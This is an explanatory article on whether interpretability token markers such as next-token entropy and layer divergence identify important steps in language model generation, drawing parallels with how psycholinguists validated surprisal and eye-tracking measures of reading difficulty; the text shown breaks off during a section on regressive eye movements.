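# Testing whether token markers find the important steps in language model generation

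## What token markers and reading measures are

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A token marker, or marker, is a score that researchers compute for each token to find where in a text the important computation or decision happens. Markers are used in interpretability research, the attempt to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They are appealing because they take little work to compute. Nobody can study ten thousand tokens closely, but a researcher can score them all and study the fifty with the highest scores.

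Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have long used similar measures. They cannot observe a reader understanding a word, so they record how long the reader's eyes stay on it and how often the eyes go back, and infer how difficult the word was to process.

### How a language model generates text

The model begins with a sequence of tokens, the prompt, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises these vectors one layer after another. Each layer has two parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head divides a total weight of 1 among the current token and those before it, drawing most on the tokens to which it gives most weight. The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately.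 *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attention update + feed-forward update

Here hₗ is the vector at one position after layer l. Since each layer only adds to the vector, it has the same number of entries at every layer. A researcher can therefore apply the model's last step to an intermediate layer and see roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there.

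That last step converts the final vector into one score z for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T), summing over every token v in the vocabulary

T is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across tokens. The software then picks the next token, either by taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It adds this token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

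Each token depends on the ones before it, and one choice can settle the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and first writes "The current year is". The model will probably answer Queen Elizabeth if the next token is 2021 and King Charles if it is 2024.

Models trained to reason write a long text before they answer, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) collected 20 traces from a 48-layer model working on hard mathematics problems. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

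### Surprisal, entropy and divergence

Work on markers repeatedly uses four formulas, and a simplified version of the head-of-state example lets us compute all of them. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. Let p be the model's final distribution after "The current year is", and let q be the prediction a researcher reads from an intermediate layer at the same position.

| Next token | Final probability p | Surprisal under p | Intermediate probability q |
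|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.0625 |
| 2021 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.875 |
| 2023 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0.0625 |

**Surprisal** is the negative log probability of the token that actually occurred, given its context:

s(w) = −log₂ p(w)

A token with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. The surprisal of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, because the probability of the sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This is useful in reading research, where the unit is the word, because a model may split a word into several tokens. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, sum the surprisals of a word's tokens.

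**Entropy** is the average surprisal that the distribution leads one to expect:

H(p) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

For the final distribution, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. When p is the model's distribution over the next token, the result is the next-token entropy. It is calculated from the probabilities before a token is chosen, so it is 1.5 bits whichever year the model produces. Entropy and surprisal can differ widely. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy would be only 0.16 bits, but either of the unlikely years, if sampled, would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

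Entropy also depends on the temperature. If p is the distribution at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the same scores give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and the entropy falls to 1.25 bits. Comparing entropies between studies therefore requires checking the temperature, and also the unit, because some authors use natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats (1.5 bits is 1.04 nats).

**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how far one distribution is from another:

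KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log₂ (p(w)/q(w))

In the example the three terms are 1.5, −0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 1.55 bits. Exchanging p and q gives 1.27 bits, so the order matters. The value grows without bound as q approaches zero for a token that has nonzero probability under p. The formula works for any pair of distributions over the same options. Bogdan and colleagues use it to compare a model's final answers with and without a given sentence in its trace.

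**Jensen-Shannon divergence** removes both inconveniences by way of the average of the two distributions, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Here m gives the three years probabilities of about 0.28, 0.56 and 0.16. The entropies of m, p and q are 1.40, 1.5 and 0.67 bits. Subtracting half the entropy of p and half the entropy of q from the entropy of m gives a divergence of 1.40 − 0.75 − 0.33 = 0.32 bits. Swapping p and q doesn't change the divergence, and it can never exceed 1 bit. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose it for these two properties when they compared the predictions of different layers in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*.

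### Why researchers use markers

The thorough methods are slow. One is to reconstruct a circuit, the internal components and connections that together produce a particular output. The AI company Anthropic reported in March 2025 that understanding the circuits its method found took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Another method is resampling, which means generating many continuations from a point in the trace to see how the distribution of final answers changes there. Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 of these continuations, or rollouts, for each sentence. Running 100 at every token would require about 420,000 rollouts for an average trace.

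A marker avoids most of this computation. The model already computes its next-token distribution, so calculating the entropy takes almost no extra computation. Attention weights and intermediate predictions require access to the model's internals but little extra computation, and gradients require a second, backward pass through the network.

There are four main families:

- Next-token entropy picks out positions where the model spreads its probability over several tokens.
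- Attention markers use the weights inside attention heads, either to see how evenly a head spreads its weight over earlier tokens (attention entropy) or to see how much weight later text gives to a particular token or sentence (attention received).
- Divergence markers compare two predictions for the same position, most often one from an intermediate layer and the final one (layer divergence).
- Gradient attribution estimates how much an output, such as the probability of a given answer, would change with a small change in a token's representation.

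Scores of this kind tend to vary widely along a trace, which makes them attractive for selecting tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed next-token entropy for more than a million tokens that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote on competition mathematics. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and fragments of code or formulas mostly had the lowest. Layer divergence also varies by token. In an answer that Chen and colleagues plotted, the model came close to its final prediction in fairly shallow layers for words such as "and" and "is", but only in deep layers for the tokens after a plus or equals sign. Even within one family, a score depends on the definition chosen. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from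 LLM Generation* (2026) instead uses the layer from which the top-ranked token no longer changes, and finds that most tokens settle late in most of the six models it examines.

### How researchers measure reading

When people read, their eyes jump along the line of text and rest between jumps. Each rest is called a fixation and usually lasts 150 to 500 milliseconds, according to Schotter and Dillon's (2025) *A beginner's guide to eye tracking for psycholinguistic studies of reading*. Readers skip about 30% of words. About 10 to 15% of jumps go backward to an earlier word, and these are called regressive eye movements.

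An eye tracker records where each fixation fell and how long it lasted. From this record researchers derive several measures for each word:

- *First fixation duration* is the length of the first fixation on the word.
- *Gaze duration* is the sum of all fixations on the word from the moment the eyes first land on it until they first leave it.
- *Go-past time* is the sum of all fixations from the moment the eyes first land on the word until they move beyond it to later text. It includes any time spent rereading earlier words.
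- *Total reading time* is the sum of all fixations on the word, whenever they occur.

The differences are clearest in a misleading sentence. One of Schotter and Dillon's examples is "While Mary bathed the baby spat up on the bed", where many readers first think Mary bathed the baby. A reader might look at "spat" for 240 milliseconds and then again for 120, jump back to "bathed" for 200, return to "spat" for 150, continue to "up", and, after reaching the end of the sentence, go back to "spat" for another 100.

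| Measure for "spat" | Fixations that count (ms) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 240 | 240 ms |
| Gaze duration | 240 + 120 | 360 ms |
| Go-past time | 240 + 120 + 200 + 150 | 710 ms |
| Total reading time | 240 + 120 + 150 + 100 | 610 ms |

Go-past time exceeds total reading time here because it includes the 200 milliseconds on "bathed". The measures differ less when the material is easier. In *Segmented relations between online reading behaviors, text properties, and reader–text interactions* (Gong and Shuai, 2023), 44 young adults read 72 simple sentences. First fixations averaged 237 milliseconds, gaze durations 294 and total reading times 378, and the eyes moved backward after 16% of first readings of a word.

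Researchers have to decide how to count words that readers skip. Wilcox and colleagues give them a reading time of zero, while Gong and Shuai leave them out because a reader who skips a word may still have processed it. The choice can change a word's average a good deal. Schotter and Dillon report that readers skip "the" about half the time. If readers spent 200 milliseconds on it when they did look at it, its average gaze duration would be about 100 milliseconds with skips counted as zero and 200 with skips left out.

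In self-paced reading, participants press a key to reveal each word while the others stay masked, and the time between presses counts as the reading time. The method is simple and needs no eye tracker, but it can't record regressive eye movements, and key presses lag behind mental processing. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) describes the resulting "spillover", in which a difficult word lengthens the reading times of the words after it. Participants can also tap through a sentence without taking it in. To discourage this, *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) put a comprehension question after every sentence and offered a 15% bonus for answering at least 80% correctly.

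### The link between a score and a process

If a bored participant presses the key without reading, the computer records the times accurately, but they don't measure reading. Every measure above has the same gap between what is recorded and what it is meant to measure, though it is less visible. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, use the term "indirect operationalization" for replacing something unmeasurable, such as attention, with something measurable that has an observable relationship to it. They add that once a field stops discussing such a substitute, newcomers may mistake it for the thing itself.

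Inferring a mental process from eye movements requires what Schotter and Dillon call a linking hypothesis, which specifies how the process shows up in those movements. Processes and measures rarely match one to one. Most regressive eye movements cover only a word or two and correct a jump that overshot its target, an error that has little to do with comprehension. Others take the reader back to a phrase that now needs a new interpretation, and some may only give the reader time to work out the sentence from memory. A simple count of backward movements combines all of these.

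Next-token entropy has the same weakness. It is 1 bit when a model splits its probability evenly between 2021 and 2024, and also 1 bit when the even split is between "so" and "thus", even though the first choice may change the answer and the second probably won't.

Interpretability researchers can test their markers more directly than psycholinguists could test reading measures. They can go back to a token, replace it with an alternative and let the model continue. This takes a lot of computation, but it gives them a direct reference measure for testing a marker that takes much less. Psycholinguists could not return a reader to the same state and change what happened next, so they had to defend their measures by predicting reading times they had not yet seen and by changing the text to see whether eye movements changed.

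## How surprisal was validated as a measure of reading difficulty

Surprisal theory holds that the time a reader needs for a word rises in proportion to the word's surprisal. The linguist John Hale proposed the idea in 2001, and Roger Levy gave it a more general basis in 2008. Psycholinguists have since tested it on millions of reading times. The theory predicted reading times well for ordinary text in every language they tried, but poorly for sentences written to mislead the reader.

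### Why surprisal should measure difficulty

Hale's theory assumes that a reader holds several interpretations of an unfinished sentence, each with a probability, and that a new word rules some of them out. Hale added up the probabilities of all the grammatical structures compatible with the words so far, once before the new word and once after it. The second sum divided by the first is the probability of the word in its context. The negative log of that ratio is the word's surprisal, which measures how much probability the word eliminated.

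Levy arrived at the same quantity by asking how far the reader's beliefs move, using Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distance. Let T be a complete interpretation of the sentence, including all its words. When the reader sees the word w, Bayes' rule gives

P(T | context, w) = P(T | context) / P(w | context)

for every T in which w comes next, and zero for every other T. All the surviving interpretations grow by the same factor, 1/P(w | context). The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the survivors, and since the factor never varies, the average is simply

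KL(after‖before) = log₂(1/P(w | context)) = −log₂ P(w | context) = s(w)

Suppose only two interpretations allow the next word, and each has a probability of 1/16 before the word appears. Afterward, each has a probability of 1/2. Both probabilities have grown eightfold, so the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The word's probability was 2/16, so its surprisal is also 3 bits.

This is a proof about probabilities, so predicting reading time from surprisal requires a further assumption. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, trace this assumption to a footnote in Levy's paper: if the brain represents probabilities as levels of activation, a larger change of belief is a larger physical change and should take more effort. Reading time should then depend on the ratio between probabilities. A fall from 0.001 to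 0.0001 should slow the reader as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, because both add 3.3 bits of surprisal.

Nobody can directly observe the probabilities a reader assigns to possible next words, so researchers have traditionally estimated them with the cloze task. People see the beginning of a text and guess the next word, and the share who guess a given word serves as its probability. With 100 participants the smallest share above zero is 1%, so the task can't distinguish a probability of 0.1% from one of 0.01%. Most researchers now take the probabilities from a language model instead, so each test of the theory also tests how closely the model resembles a human reader.

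### The standard test

Long words take longer to read, and they also tend to be rare and hard to predict. A plain correlation between surprisal and reading time would therefore prove little. The usual solution is to compare two regressions, formulas that predict a word's reading time from its properties. In the version that Wilcox and colleagues used, the baseline regression contains the length and frequency of the word and of the two words before it, to allow for spillover. The second regression adds the surprisals of the same three words. The researchers fit both to nine tenths of the data and score them on the remaining tenth, then rotate until every tenth has served as the test set. The score is the held-out gain:

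gain = average over unseen words of [log f(time | baseline + surprisal) − log f(time | baseline)]

Here f is the probability density that a regression assigns to the observed reading time. A positive gain means that surprisal provides information about reading times that length and frequency do not. A useless predictor yields a gain of zero, or a negative gain if the regression has fitted noise.

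Wilcox and colleagues ran this test in eleven languages from five language families. In each language, 29 to 54 native speakers read the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in translation. With surprisals from a single multilingual model, the gain was significant in every language for both gaze duration and total reading time. The gain was less consistent for first fixation duration, which the researchers had expected because that measure mainly reflects word recognition.

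The effects are small. For gaze duration the gain was between 0.012 and 0.040, so adding surprisal raised the predicted density at a typical reading time by 1 to 4%. Each extra bit of surprisal lengthened the gaze on the word by 2 to 4 milliseconds and the gaze on the following word by up to 2. A word a thousand times less probable than another has about 10 more bits of surprisal, so readers would look at it for only 20 to 40 milliseconds longer. The result is convincing because the size of the effect hardly changed between languages as different as Finnish, Hebrew and Korean.

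### The shape of the curve

A positive gain shows that unpredictable words take longer to read. Several theories predict this, but they disagree about the shape of the curve relating reading time to probability. If readers save time by preparing for words they expect, the time saved should be proportional to the word's probability. Readers would then save almost no time on improbable words, so reading time should barely change below a probability of about 2%. Surprisal theory instead predicts that reading time keeps rising as the probability falls towards zero. Some researchers have argued for a still steeper curve, in which very surprising words take longer to read than their surprisal would suggest.

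Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, compared these curves on six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. The datasets came from eye tracking, self-paced reading and the Maze task, in which the participant chooses at each step between the true next word and a wrong one. The researchers first fitted a neural-network regression that could learn a curve of any shape and allow for delayed effects. They then fitted restricted versions in which reading time had to be proportional to probability or to surprisal raised to a fixed power (1/2, 3/4, 1, 4/3 or 2), and compared all the models on the quarter of the data they had set aside for testing.

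Probability did worse than every version based on surprisal. Among the fixed shapes, plain surprisal did best, and the unrestricted curve had no significant advantage over it. These results count heavily against the idea that readers only save time on words they expect. The strongest support for it had come from controlled experiments by Brothers and Kuperberg in 2021, which used cloze probabilities. When Shain and colleagues reanalyzed those data with probabilities from the language model GPT-2, surprisal again fitted better than probability.

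The evidence against a slightly steeper curve is much weaker. Powers of surprisal close to 1 performed almost equally well, and on the largest dataset the power 4/3 beat plain surprisal. Wilcox and colleagues compared straight and curved fits in their eleven languages and found no significant difference in any of them. The reading data can support little more than the claim that reading difficulty is roughly proportional to surprisal.

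### When entropy adds to surprisal

A word's surprisal can affect readers only after they have seen the word, whereas entropy is available earlier. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) asked whether readers also plan their reading time in advance, based on how surprising they expect the next word to be. Psycholinguists call this expected surprisal "contextual entropy". In practice, they calculate it over the next token because summing over all possible words is intractable, so it is the same as next-token entropy.

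The test again measures held-out gain, but the baseline now includes surprisal. Adding the entropy at the current word improved predictions on three of four English datasets: two of self-paced reading and one of newspaper articles read under an eye tracker. It gave no gain on the fourth, Provo, an eye-tracking dataset of short paragraphs. Replacing the word's surprisal with entropy made predictions worse on Provo and made no significant difference on the other three.

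Part of entropy's effect comes from skipping. Readers have to decide whether to skip a word before identifying it, and in the newspaper data surprisal added nothing to entropy's predictions of these decisions. When Pimentel and colleagues excluded skipped words, entropy still improved predictions of reading time in the newspaper data, but by less. The surprisal of earlier words usually improved predictions too, while the entropy at those words did not do so consistently. Uncertainty about a word seems to affect how long readers spend on that word but to have little effect on later words.

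Ordinary entropy is the α = 1 case of Rényi entropy, a family of formulas in which the parameter α determines how much weight improbable options get. With α = 1/2, which comes closer to counting the plausible next words, the gain on the largest self-paced dataset was more than twice as large as with ordinary entropy. This version also did better than surprisal when it replaced surprisal, both on that dataset and in the newspaper data, but the advantage in the newspaper data disappeared when skipped words were excluded.

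The results in other languages are weaker. Wilcox and colleagues found that adding entropy to surprisal improved the prediction of gaze duration in eight of eleven languages, but the improvement was significant only in English, Greek and Turkish. It was also significant when they pooled all the languages. Replacing surprisal with entropy made the prediction worse in seven languages. Entropy therefore adds modestly to surprisal, and a study that left surprisal out of its baseline would overstate entropy's contribution.

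### Better language models make worse predictors

All these results depend on the language model that supplies the probabilities. Work up to about 2020 suggested that the better a model predicts text, the better its surprisals predict reading times. Researchers later found that this pattern did not hold for larger models.

Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, ranging from about 124 million to 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used self-paced reading times for ten stories and go-past times for newspaper editorials. In each family and on both datasets, surprisal from the smallest model improved predictions of reading times the most, and the fit steadily worsened as model size increased. The same pattern appeared in the six datasets of Shain and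 colleagues, where surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than surprisal from GPT-3, which has more than a thousand times as many parameters.

Oh and Schuler found that reading times predicted from surprisal were too short for nouns and adjectives, and especially for names, and that the shortfall grew with the size of the model. A large model is trained on so much text that it can often predict a name or technical term that a human reader would not expect. Its surprisal for that word is therefore low, even though the reader slows down.

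Overconfidence is a second possible cause. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, tested it by raising the temperature, which flattens a model's distribution. The smallest GPT-2 did best with no adjustment, while the largest did best at a temperature of 1.75, which closed 59% of the gap between the two models on self-paced reading and 52% on gaze duration. Liu and Mei chose the temperature that best fitted the self-paced reading times, so these figures probably overstate how much of the gap overconfidence explains. The remaining gap fits the idea that large models predict too many particular words too well. The smallest GPT-2's gain was 62% larger than the largest's on the rarest third of words, compared with 14% larger on the most common third.

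Human guesses also still contain information that the models miss. Liu and Mei found that adding cloze probabilities improved the prediction of eye movements for every model they tested this way, and that the improvement was greater for larger models. The evidence conflicts on whether cloze or a language model predicts better alone. In Liu and Mei's analysis of the Provo corpus, cloze beat every language model, but Shain and colleagues found GPT-2 at least as good as cloze on the same corpus.

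Language models that predicted text better also predicted reading difficulty better, but only over a certain range of models. This makes it harder to choose a measure, because the models' performance on text didn't show where that range ended.

### Garden-path sentences

The more serious failure concerns garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they later have to abandon. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most readers think the girl is feeding the lamb until they reach "remained" and have to reinterpret the sentence to mean that somebody fed the lamb to her. Adding "who was" before "fed" removes the ambiguity, so the difference in reading time between the two versions measures how much the misreading slows readers down.

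Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, collected self-paced reading times from 2,000 people for three constructions of this kind, with 24 pairs of sentences for each.

| Key verb | Misleading version | What the clear version adds | Slowdown in readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| fed | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm. | "who was" before "fed" | largest |
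| attacked | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm. | a comma after "attacked" | intermediate |
| found | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm. | "that" after "found" | smallest |

The participants also read ordinary sentences, which the researchers used to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time. If surprisal theory is right, this rate should be the same for every sentence. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give a simplified version of the calculation for the "fed" sentences. GPT-2's surprisal over "remained" and the two words after it was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, this predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds, but readers slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds. Across the study, according to Yoshida and colleagues,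 surprisal predicted about a tenth to a thirtieth of the observed slowdown.

At 2 milliseconds per bit, surprisal could account for the 300-millisecond difference only if those three words were 150 bits more surprising in the misleading version than in the clear one. Readers would have to consider them about 10⁴⁵ times less probable.

This has two possible explanations. Language models may assign the wrong probabilities, in which case the theory could still be right about people. Or the theory may be incomplete, because a misled reader has to go back and reanalyze the sentence, which takes time that even correct next-word probabilities would not account for. Three papers from 2026 test these possibilities.

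"Remained" may have a lower surprisal in a language model than it would for a human reader because the model still has the correct parse, or grammatical analysis, available after the reader has dropped it. Timkey and colleagues tested this with networks that build explicit parses as they predict words, and they limited how many parses the network could keep, from 1,000 down to one. Keeping fewer increased the predicted slowdown, which was greatest with roughly two to ten parses. With only one, the network analyzed even the clear sentences badly, and the difference between the versions shrank. The predicted slowdowns were still far too small, and they were too small even when the researchers removed every correct parse and forced the network onto the wrong one.

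That last condition is the most informative because it shows that the number of parses can't be the main problem. "Remained" is ungrammatical on the wrong parse, yet the network still gave it far too much probability to account for the human slowdown. Limiting the number of parses also made the networks worse at predicting reading times for ordinary sentences. Timkey and colleagues take the results as a sign that reanalysis adds difficulty of its own. They cite earlier eye-tracking work in which surprisal could account for garden-path effects when readers did not reread, but greatly underestimated how often they would.

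Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model could produce surprisals that match human reading times on the garden-path sentences. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on those sentences until its surprisals, converted into milliseconds, matched the reading times. They estimated the conversion rate on words outside the critical region, so the training could not succeed just by raising the number of milliseconds per bit of surprisal. They then tested the model on sentences that shared neither the ambiguous verbs nor the critical words with the training set.

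The original GPT-2 predicted 7% of the slowdown at the word after "remained" in the "fed" sentences, 15% in the "attacked" sentences and 19% in the "found" sentences. After training, it predicted 73%, 73% and 83%. Its surprisals also predicted reading times in three collections of ordinary text better than before, although it became somewhat worse at predicting the text itself. Training on the "fed" sentences alone raised the slowdown it predicted for the "found" sentences from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so what the model learned was not specific to one construction.

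The result removes one argument against surprisal theory, that no neural language model could produce surprisals of the right size. It supports the theory less than the percentages suggest, because the model learned from the slowdowns that the theory was supposed to predict. Yoshida and colleagues raise this problem themselves. If researchers may train a model until its surprisals fit, almost any pattern of reading times might count as a success, and the theory could never be shown to be wrong.

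They found some limit to this flexibility. Readers spend longer on "attacked" in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", a difference that most researchers attribute to memory. The same kind of training reproduced at most 22% of this difference, and in most cases it made the predictions for ordinary text worse. To make the test firmer, Yoshida and colleagues suggest restricting how researchers may obtain the probabilities, for example by training only on as much natural text as a person would encounter, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing parses.

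**Counting only the change in structure.** Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, change the measure instead. Levy's derivation works because a complete interpretation includes the words. If one considers the grammatical structure alone, surprisal splits into two parts:

surprisal = KL(structures after‖structures before) + expected surprisal of the word given the structure

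Zhou and colleagues propose that garden-path difficulty comes from the part of surprisal that reflects changed beliefs about a sentence's structure, which they call syntactic belief update. "The dog chased the table" ends in a much more surprising word than "The dog chased the cat", but the two sentences have the same structure, so nearly all of the difference falls in the rest of surprisal. The researchers trained a parser to assign probabilities to the possible structures of a sentence while its later words were hidden, and measured how far those probabilities moved with each new word. Syntactic belief update can never be larger than surprisal, so separating it out only helps if a bit of structural change slows readers more than other bits do. The researchers also tried other divergences, and those that emphasize the most probable structures came closest to the human slowdowns.

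Their measure ranked the three garden-path constructions in the right order of difficulty. Ordinary surprisal put the "fed" sentences, which are the hardest for people, level with the "found" sentences, which are the easiest. The new measure still underestimated how much readers slowed down, and more so when the researchers used ordinary sentences to set the conversion rate between the measure and reading time, as Huang and colleagues had done. It was also no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences within a construction would be harder, although reading times for individual sentences are so noisy that no measure could have done very well.

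### Why the standard test missed the problem

Surprisal passed the standard test in eleven languages while missing most of the difficulty in these sentences. This can happen because held-out gain is an average over words, and severe garden paths are rare in ordinary text. Suppose one word in 10,000 slows readers by 300 milliseconds and surprisal accounts for 8 of those milliseconds. The average prediction is then off by only an extra 0.03 milliseconds per word, too little to notice, even though the reader's understanding of the sentence broke down at that word. Huang and colleagues found the failure only because they wrote sentences they knew would cause the difficulty. A token marker could likewise score well on average over all tokens but poorly at the few that decide the answer.

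## How fixation times and regressive eye movements were validated

An eye tracker records gaze duration, which is how long the eyes rest on a word. Researchers need further assumptions to treat this as the time spent understanding the word. The psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter made two in *A theory of reading* (1980). The immediacy assumption is that readers interpret each word as soon as they reach it. The eye-mind assumption is that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it, and that the mind processes only that word.

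### The eye-mind assumption

Just and Carpenter averaged 14 readers' gaze durations on each word and predicted the averages from properties such as the word's frequency and number of syllables. These properties accounted for 72% of the variance. They interpreted the regression coefficients as the time that mental operations take, such as 52 milliseconds for each syllable.

Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, objected that these estimates of added reading time depended on which other predictors were in the regression. In their data from six people reading the opening of a Camus novel, syllable count explained 32% of the variance in gaze duration when they entered it first, but only 5% after word frequency.

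Their more damaging objection came from a simulation Kliegl had built, which placed fixations on a text almost at random, using jumps of realistic length. It contained no language processing, yet it produced longer gaze durations on longer words, because long words were more likely to receive two fixations and short words more likely to receive none. Averaging over more simulated readers raised the correlation between word length and gaze duration from 0.47 with two readers to 0.77 with eight. Kliegl and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare their coefficients with those from such a simulation rather than with zero.

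Skipped words are a problem for the eye-mind assumption. Just and Carpenter's method gave them a processing time of zero, but readers take in many of the words they skip. Cooley, Emmorey and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting the Signers’ Eye-movements in English Reading (SEER) Corpus*, recorded 101 hearing readers and 41 deaf readers who had learned sign language early. The hearing readers skipped 42% of words on first reading and still answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly. They could do so partly because readers also see text beyond the word they are looking at. Skilled hearing readers of English can preview up to 14 or 15 characters to the right.

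Researchers can remove the preview by hiding the next word until the eyes reach it. *Regressions during Reading* (Inhoff, Kim and Radach, 2019) describes an experiment in which a three-letter word such as "tax" was either visible from the start or hidden behind random letters until the eyes crossed the space before it. Readers skipped the word 687 times. In 292 of those cases, random letters had hidden it until they jumped, so they could not have recognized it beforehand. When readers read on after a skip, their gaze stayed on the following word for about half a second, and longest if they had skipped random letters. They probably spent much of that time working out the word they had missed, which is an extreme case of spillover.

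People sometimes reach the end of a page and realize they have taken in none of it, although their eyes kept moving along the lines. A researcher can still measure how long each fixation lasted, but can learn little about comprehension from those durations.

The time spent on a word partly reflects the processing of that word. *Processing Information During Regressions* (Sturt and Kwon, 2018) reports an experiment in which people read either "There was an old horse that John had ridden" or the same sentence with "house" for "horse". Their first fixation on "ridden" lasted 208 milliseconds on average in the sensible version and 216 in the absurd one, so the meaning of the sentence affected the eyes within a single fixation. But the time spent on a word also includes work on its neighbors and the effects of where the eyes happened to land.

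### Reliability for words and for readers

A measure of word difficulty should at least give similar results in two groups of readers. To check this, researchers divide the readers into halves, average the measure for each word within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. This is word-level reliability. For reader-level reliability they divide the words instead, average each reader's odd-numbered and even-numbered words separately, and correlate the two averages across readers. Since each half contains only half the data, they then estimate the reliability of the whole set with the Spearman-Brown formula:

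reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

Here r is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.62, for instance, gives a reliability of 0.77.

In *Wave 2 of the Multilingual Eye-Movement Corpus (MECO)*, Siegelman, Schroeder and colleagues (2025) calculated reader-level and word-level reliability for 654 people reading in 13 languages. Reader-level reliability was above 0.9 for every eye-movement measure at every site. Word-level reliability, which a study of word difficulty depends on, averaged 0.71. People who look longer at odd-numbered words almost always look longer at even-numbered ones too, but two groups of readers agree less closely about which words take longer to read. This is partly because each person read well over a thousand words, while each site tested only 16 to 57 people.

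The table shows two MECO samples beside the SEER figures. Cooley and colleagues do not say whether they divided words or readers, but their values are much closer to MECO's word-level results than to its reader-level ones.

| Measure | SEER, hearing | SEER, deaf | MECO, UK English | MECO, German (Zurich) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Gaze duration | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
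| Total reading time | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Skipping | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Regressive eye movements to the word | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Regressive eye movements from the word | 0.51 | 0.39 | not reported | not reported |

In the SEER corpus, regressive eye movements were less reliable than gaze duration and skipping in both groups. In the UK sample, however, returns to a word were more reliable than gaze duration. Regressive movements away from a word were the least reliable, and they are rare. Hearing readers made one from 9% of the words they fixated, so in a group of 50 readers at most four or five would do so at a typical word, and one or two more or fewer would change the rate considerably.

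In *Replicate Me if You Can*, Haller, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who react strongly to a given property of words in one session do so again in another. They recorded the eye movements of 131 German speakers in two sessions about a week apart, with different texts of about 2,200 words each time. They used a statistical model to estimate how much more time each reader spent looking at longer or more surprising words, and how closely these individual effects agreed between sessions.

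The correlation was 0.76 for word length (95% interval 0.67 to 0.84) and 0.25 for surprisal (−0.20 to 0.64). The surprisal interval is too wide to establish whether sensitivity to surprisal is a stable trait. How often a person made regressive eye movements was very stable between sessions (0.86), but the effect of surprisal on that frequency was almost uncorrelated between sessions (0.05, also with a wide interval).

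Surprisal did lengthen reading times in the group as a whole. These results are compatible because if everybody slows down by about the same amount, the average effect is easy to detect but people hardly differ from one another. Psychologists call this the reliability paradox. In these data, the standard deviation between readers in the effect of surprisal on gaze duration was only 1 to 2% of the noise in individual gaze durations, compared with 11% for word length. Haller and colleagues also simulated 100 people whose responses differed only slightly, and found that the correlation between sessions rose from 0.06 with five trials per person to 0.91 with 3,000.

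A measure can therefore be good for comparing words but poor for comparing readers. Comparing readers is even harder across methods. Among the 60 people who also completed two sessions of self-paced reading, overall reading speed with the eye tracker correlated at only about 0.3 with overall speed in self-paced reading.

We can't tell from any of these figures what a measure reflects. Kliegl's random simulation would probably have had high word-level reliability, because long words would have received more fixations in both halves of the data.

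### Why the eyes go back

Regressive eye movements are harder to interpret than fixation times because readers may look back to reprocess a misunderstood phrase, to gain time, or to correct an eye movement that landed in the wrong place. If they look back only to gain time, it shouldn't matter much where their eyes go.

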